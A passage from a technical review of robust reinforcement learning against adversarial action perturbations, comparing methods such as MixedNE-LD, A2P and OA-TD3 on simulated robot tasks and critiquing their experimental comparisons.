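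The set-up favoured MixedNE-LD in two ways. Kamalaruban and colleagues tried 24 combinations of noise settings for it on each task, and six for each alternative. Even if the scores differed only by luck, the best of 24 would beat the best of six by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. MixedNE-LD also made more updates from the same data, because K rose from 1 to as many as 15 during training.

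In a further experiment, Kamalaruban and colleagues removed both the second advantage and the adversary by setting α = 0 and K = 1, which leaves ordinary DDPG with noise in the actor's updates. When masses and frictions were changed, this version did as well as or better than the gradient-trained policies that had faced an adversary. The researchers recommend it in practice because it needs much less computation.

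Noise in the weights can produce much of the robustness to new masses and frictions without any adversary. Eysenbach and Levine's results with maximum-entropy learning also suggested that robustness doesn't require an adversary. It remains unclear whether Langevin noise is better than simpler kinds, because the comparison methods explored with noise in their actions, whereas Tessler and colleagues had got their best DDPG results from noise in the weights.

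The noise also halves in size about every 14,000 updates, so less than 1% of it is left after 100,000 updates. For much of a long run, MixedNE-LD is therefore close to ordinary gradient training.

Kamalaruban and colleagues repeated the tests with TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counter overestimation. This version outperformed SAC (soft actor-critic), a maximum-entropy method without an adversary, on every task except Walker, a two-legged robot.

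One small experiment did disturb the actions. An agent moved along a line, and with probability ρ a uniformly random move replaced its own. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained policies at ρ = 0.2 and tested them at values of ρ from 0 to 0.4. The noisy updates again did better than the alternatives, whether or not training included an adversary.

### A2P: changing the strength during training

All these methods need a value for α before training. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) first measured how much this choice matters in an NR-MDP. Training at α = 0.2 clearly lowered the undisturbed reward on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while α = 0.01 did not. But when the robot's mass changed, policies trained at 0.2 kept a larger share of their reward on most tasks. Between these strengths, the undisturbed reward tended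 to fall as α rose, but not steadily, so finding a good value would take many training runs.

Their method, A2P (adaptive adversarial perturbation), starts at α = 0.1 and adjusts the strength as it goes. At each step it measures the distance d between the agent's action and the adversary's. It compares d with a running average D of earlier distances and updates

α ← α + c · sign(D − d) · σ(|D − d|).

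Here c is a learning rate, and the function σ sets the size of the change. The average is updated by D ← βD + (1 − β)d, and α stays between 0 and 1.

The formula raises α when the two actions are closer together than usual. In the text, Liu, Kuang and Wang describe the opposite rule, which weakens the attack when the adversary's action is close to the agent's. The formula is easier to justify, because blending shifts the agent's action by α times the distance between the two actions. Raising α at short distances and lowering it at long ones therefore keeps the shift steadier. For example, a distance of 0.5 at α = 0.2 gives the same shift as a distance of 1 at α = 0.1. Neither rule uses the reward, although the paper presents the method as responding to the agent's performance.

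Their test of different values of β casts doubt on how much the adjustment matters. At β = 1 the running average stays at its starting value of zero, so every distance counts as longer than usual. The formula then lowers α to zero, which turns the method into ordinary SAC. (Under the opposite rule α would rise to 1, and the agent would lose all control.) This setting still scored 2,972 on Hopper, and 2,566 when an attacker disturbed the robot's observations. The best setting, β = 0.5, scored 3,043 and 2,621, and the standard deviations were around 500 and 800. Unless c was so small that α hardly moved, the adaptive adversary made little difference to these scores.

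In their main experiments, Liu, Kuang and Wang compared A2P with SAC and with an NR version of SAC with a fixed α. They trained each on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid for a million steps with five seeds, then tested the policies in 121 combinations of mass and friction per task. A2P did best overall on all four tasks, with the clearest advantage on Hopper and Walker. During training, its reward stayed close to SAC's, while the fixed-α version fell behind. Choosing α at random in each epoch also gave less robust policies than A2P.

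These results come from tests with new masses and frictions, and the paper's only attack disturbs the robot's observations, so the results do not show how well A2P withstands disturbed actions.

### Searching for a harmful action at each step

An adversary network has to learn which actions are harmful, and it always lags somewhat behind the agent. A gradient search can instead look for a harmful action at every step. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) tests this approach on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with two engine controls. The agent is trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns a stochastic policy and limits how far each update can change it.

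Their attacker has access to the agent's policy but not the reward. It moves the sampled action step by step towards actions that are unlikely under the policy, on the assumption that a good policy rarely picks bad actions. It then scales the change down to fit a budget of 1. One version limits the sum of the changes to the two controls, and the other limits the square root of the sum of their squares. The second allows larger changes when both controls are disturbed.

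| Budget | Agent | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | ordinary | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Sum | trained under attack | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Squares | ordinary | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| Squares | trained under attack | 1.74 | 2.00 |

A score below 1 means the lander crashed or flew off the screen, and a score above 2.5 means it landed and switched off its engines. Training under attack clearly protected the agent against this attacker. With the second budget, this training also reduced the agent's reward when it was not under attack.

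Both trained agents, however, scored higher under attack than without it. A worst-case attacker could never raise the expected reward, because its budget allows it to leave the action unchanged. The search therefore did not find the most harmful actions. The agents had faced the attacker at every training step and had probably learned to benefit from its disturbances. The scores show that the agents are robust to this attacker, but not that they are robust to every disturbance within the budget.

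### A critic that expects the worst

Nie and colleagues search for the perturbation that most lowers a critic's estimate, which is a more direct measure of harm than how unlikely an action is. Their framework, OA-PI (optimal adversary-aware policy iteration), uses the additive bound ε described earlier. Its critic Q_adv(s, a) estimates the value of executing a now and facing the worst perturbation at every later step:

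Q_adv(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ min over δ of E[ Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ] ].

The outer expectation is over the next state s′, and the inner one is over an action a′ sampled from the policy at s′. Each coordinate of δ lies between −ε and ε. Each application of the right-hand side multiplies any error by at most γ, so if the values are computed exactly, the estimates converge to the policy's value against its worst adversary.

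Suppose a robot with one motor has earned a reward of 2, the policy's next action is 0.5, and γ = 0.99. Suppose also that Q_adv is 100 at 0.5 but 80 at 0.3. With ε = 0.2, the training target is 2 + 0.99 × 80 = 81.2. An ordinary critic that also valued the action 0.5 at 100 would have a target of 101.

The algorithm searches for the minimum by projected gradient descent. It computes the slope of Q_adv with respect to each coordinate of δ, moves every coordinate a small distance downhill, and clips the result to the range from −ε to ε. The printed formula has a plus sign where descent requires a minus. Training uses 15 to 20 steps, each of size ε divided by the number of steps, so a search that starts from δ = 0 can just reach the limit if the slope never changes direction. Like any gradient search, it may miss a deeper minimum in the opposite direction.

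No adversary acts in the environment during training, so the robot avoids harmful pushes, but the critic has to estimate their effects from other data. On Ant, the perturbation limit ε is 0.15 for each of eight motors, while the exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise would push all eight motors by at least 0.15 in a given combination of directions less than once in a billion steps. The worst perturbation often lies in such a corner of the allowed range, where the critic has to extrapolate.

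### Which game the algorithms solve

The equation for Q_adv and the improvement step both assume that the adversary chooses δ before the policy samples its action. Nie and colleagues' convergence proof does not keep to this order, which is the gap mentioned earlier.

Its conclusion still holds for exact policy iteration if the proof keeps a distribution over actions instead of a single action. Each improved policy's value is at least as high as the result of applying the correct optimality equation once to the old values. Each application shrinks errors by the factor γ, so repeated rounds converge to the optimal value.

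The theorem does not cover the PPO version, OA-PPO, which assumes an adversary that has seen the sampled action. In the TD3 version, OA-TD3, the actor is deterministic, so it makes no difference whether the adversary chooses before or after the agent's action is selected.

### Balancing two critics

OA-TD3 keeps TD3's ordinary critics and adds Q_adv. The actor μ is trained to maximise

w · Q(s, μ(s)) + (1 − w) · Q_adv(s, μ(s) + δ*),

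where δ* is the perturbation found by the search. Nie and colleagues tuned the weight w between 0.4 and 0.6 for each task. The result is a compromise between nominal and worst-case reward, whereas the convergence theorem concerns w = 0, which counts only the worst case.

The two critics' gradients can push the actor's weights in opposing directions. When the gradients' dot product is negative, Nie and colleagues treat them as conflicting and remove from each the part that opposes the other. For example, if the ordinary critic's gradient is (1, 0) and the worst-case critic's is (−1, 1), their projections are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). With w = 0.5, the actor moves along (0.25, 0.75), which raises both critics' estimates. The average of the original gradients, (0, 0.5), would raise only the worst-case critic's estimate.

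Projection does not help when the gradients are exactly opposite, because it reduces both to zero. In the earlier overshoot task, where the reward peaks at 0.5 and then falls steeply, the best worst-case action for ε = 0.1 is 0.42. Between 0.42 and 0.5, the ordinary critic's gradient raises the action and the worst-case critic's gradient lowers it. An actor with a single parameter therefore stops wherever it is in this range, while the plain weighted average at w = 0.5 would take it to 0.42. Exactly opposite gradients are less likely in a large network because it has many more parameters.

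In a maze task, the agent pushes a ball towards a goal by applying forces in two directions. TD3 learned a path close to the walls, where a small disturbance can cause a collision, whereas OA-TD3 learned one that stays further from the walls.

OA-PPO uses the same weighting but no projection. It combines PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than average with the value of Q_adv at the perturbed action.

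### Scores under five test conditions

Nie and colleagues tested every policy without disturbance and under four attacks, which add to each motor's command:

- **random:** a uniformly random amount between −ε and ε
- **extreme:** either −ε or ε, at random
- **Min-Q:** the perturbation that most lowers an ordinary Q-function, which assumes no further disturbance
- **Min-OA-Q:** the perturbation that most lowers Q_adv, which takes later attacks into account.

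They trained new Q-functions for the last two attacks against each policy. They also tested TD3 trained with random action noise and the older PR and NR methods, reporting whichever of PR and NR scored higher in each test.

| Task and method | None | Random | Extreme | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: TD3 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 4,656 | 3,435 | 719 |
| Ant: TD3 with noise | 5,330 | 4,766 | 4,360 | 3,283 | 2,130 |
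| Ant: PR or NR | 705 | 439 | 411 | 184 | 56 |
| Ant: OA-TD3 | 6,228 | 5,793 | 5,201 | 4,928 | 2,853 |
| Hopper: TD3 | 3,155 | 2,145 | 2,134 | 1,110 | 621 |
| Hopper: TD3 with noise | 2,887 | 2,814 | 2,519 | 1,149 | 778 |
| Hopper: PR or NR | 2,865 | 2,830 | 2,791 | 2,381 | 806 |
| Hopper: OA-TD3 | 3,618 | 3,433 | 3,174 | 2,554 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah: TD3 | 9,745 | 8,985 | 7,661 | 5,984 | 2,941 |
| HalfCheetah: TD3 with noise | 11,167 | 10,485 | 8,802 | 6,379 | 2,902 |
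| HalfCheetah: PR or NR | 1,461 | 1,390 | 1,357 | 1,323 | 676 |
| HalfCheetah: OA-TD3 | 12,088 | 11,036 | 9,519 | 7,786 | 3,228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest average in every column, as it did on Walker, but some of its leads are small compared with the variation between runs. Without disturbance, it leads TD3 by 680 points on Ant, where TD3's margin of error alone is 815, and by 2,343 points on HalfCheetah, more than three times the combined margin. Under Min-Q, OA-TD3 is clearly ahead of TD3 on all three robots. Under Min-OA-Q, its lead over TD3 is equally clear only on Ant, and on HalfCheetah the two methods are within the margin of error.

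Even OA-TD3 lost about three quarters of its reward on Hopper and HalfCheetah under the strongest attack. On Walker, a policy trained at ε = 0.2 scored 4,725 without an attack, 4,099 under a Min-OA-Q attack at ε = 0.1, and 1,172 under the same attack at ε = 0.2. Training for a given bound therefore did not ensure a high reward at that bound.

Much of OA-TD3's gain in undisturbed tests seems to depend on the projection. Without it, OA-TD3 scored 5,587 on Ant, 3,073 on Hopper and 10,458 on HalfCheetah, much closer to TD3's scores. Training with random noise scored higher on HalfCheetah, at 11,167. The second critic still helped against strong attacks on Ant, where OA-TD3 without the projection scored 4,565 under Min-Q, compared with 3,435 for TD3.

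OA-PPO also had the highest averages in all three tasks of Nie and colleagues' main PPO comparison. On Hopper it scored 3,413 undisturbed and 2,575 under Min-OA-Q, while PPO scored 3,180 and 1,473. Replacing Q_adv with an ordinary Q-function reduced OA-PPO's score under attack to 1,852, which suggests that planning for later attacks helps.

The underlying algorithm can also affect these scores considerably. Under Min-OA-Q, plain PPO scored higher on Hopper than OA-TD3 (1,473 against 914), although PPO had no robust training. The comparison is rough, because the PPO policies generally trained for longer and each policy faced its own learned attack. A stochastic policy may be harder to attack, or PPO may have found a steadier gait.

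The inner search makes training slower. On HalfCheetah, a million steps took 5.5 hours for OA-TD3 and 2.1 hours for TD3. OA-TD3 matched TD3's undisturbed reward after 429,000 steps, which took 2.35 hours. The method therefore saves interaction with the environment more than computing time.

### How Nie and colleagues ran the older methods

The older methods scored only 705 on Ant, but the comparison was uneven. Nie and colleagues trained the PR and NR methods with the settings that Tessler and colleagues had recommended after tuning on Hopper, whereas they adjusted OA-TD3's ε and w for each task. The older methods did well on Hopper and badly on Ant and HalfCheetah, as one would expect if the settings did not transfer.

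Nie and colleagues also do not state which learning algorithm the older methods used. If those methods used DDPG, as in the original work, some of the gap reflects the difference between DDPG and TD3. The comparison does not include a DDPG run without an adversary, which would have shown how much.

The training disturbances did not match those in the tests either. At the recommended α = 0.1, an NR adversary can shift an action near zero by only 0.1, while the tests on Hopper and HalfCheetah allowed shifts of up to 0.2. An NR-MDP equivalent to the tests would have needed α = 1/6 and a wider range of actions.

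On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the older methods lost a smaller share of their reward under Min-Q. They kept 83% on Hopper, compared with 71% for OA-TD3 and 35% for TD3. They kept 91% on HalfCheetah, but their initial reward was only 1,461, so they had less to lose. On Ant they kept 26%, compared with 79% for OA-TD3. The results support OA-TD3 as a practical improvement over TD3 on several tasks, but they do not show that a worst-case critic is better than an adversary network when both use the same learning algorithm and are tuned equally carefully.

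### Other disturbances and uses

Attacks on actions have been studied less than attacks on observations, according to *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, which tests legged robots under random and adversarial disturbances. The follow-up, *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, covers errors that multiply the robot's commands by factors fixed for a whole episode, as when a motor is worn. At α = 0.1, an NR adversary can reproduce any such factor between 0.8 and 1 if the agent's policy is deterministic. But it can also change the factor at every step, so an NR policy may be more cautious than necessary. An agent with memory could work out the factor from its first few steps. The fine-tuning method does not cover delayed commands or motors that reach their limits.

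*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) applies both models to drones that must avoid conflicts with other aircraft. Its NR version uses Langevin noise to look for a mixed equilibrium, as MixedNE-LD does.

*Neetyabhas* (Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues, 2026) applies an NR-MDP to epidemic policy. It simulates 1,000 people who each decide whether to wear masks, get vaccinated and go shopping. Once a week for 100 days, a policymaker sets the start and end dates of a lockdown and of vaccination for three age groups. The policymaker learns with DDPG or TD3, and the adversary represents people who do not follow the rules.

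Blending fits this interpretation poorly. If the policymaker starts a lockdown on day 10 and the adversary chooses day 60, blending with α = 0.1 starts the lockdown for everyone on day 15. This is more like a late lockdown than one that a tenth of the population ignores. About 10% of the simulation's inhabitants already break lockdowns whatever the policymaker does.

Venugopalan and colleagues compared plain DDPG and TD3 with versions that allow for uncertainty in actions, measurements or both. They varied the supply of masks and vaccines, the initial infections and the amount of random noise, and ran each setting three times. An NR version without the measurement component did best in three of the five supply scenarios. This was the DDPG version when good masks or weaker vaccines were plentiful, and the TD3 version when good masks were scarce. With eight algorithms and three runs per setting,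 some of these rankings may be due to chance. Average reward over training did not distinguish the methods, so Venugopalan and colleagues ranked them by the height and variability of infections, hospitalisations, deaths and poverty. By that measure, the plain versions did about as well as the uncertainty-aware ones when noise was low, but worse when it was higher.
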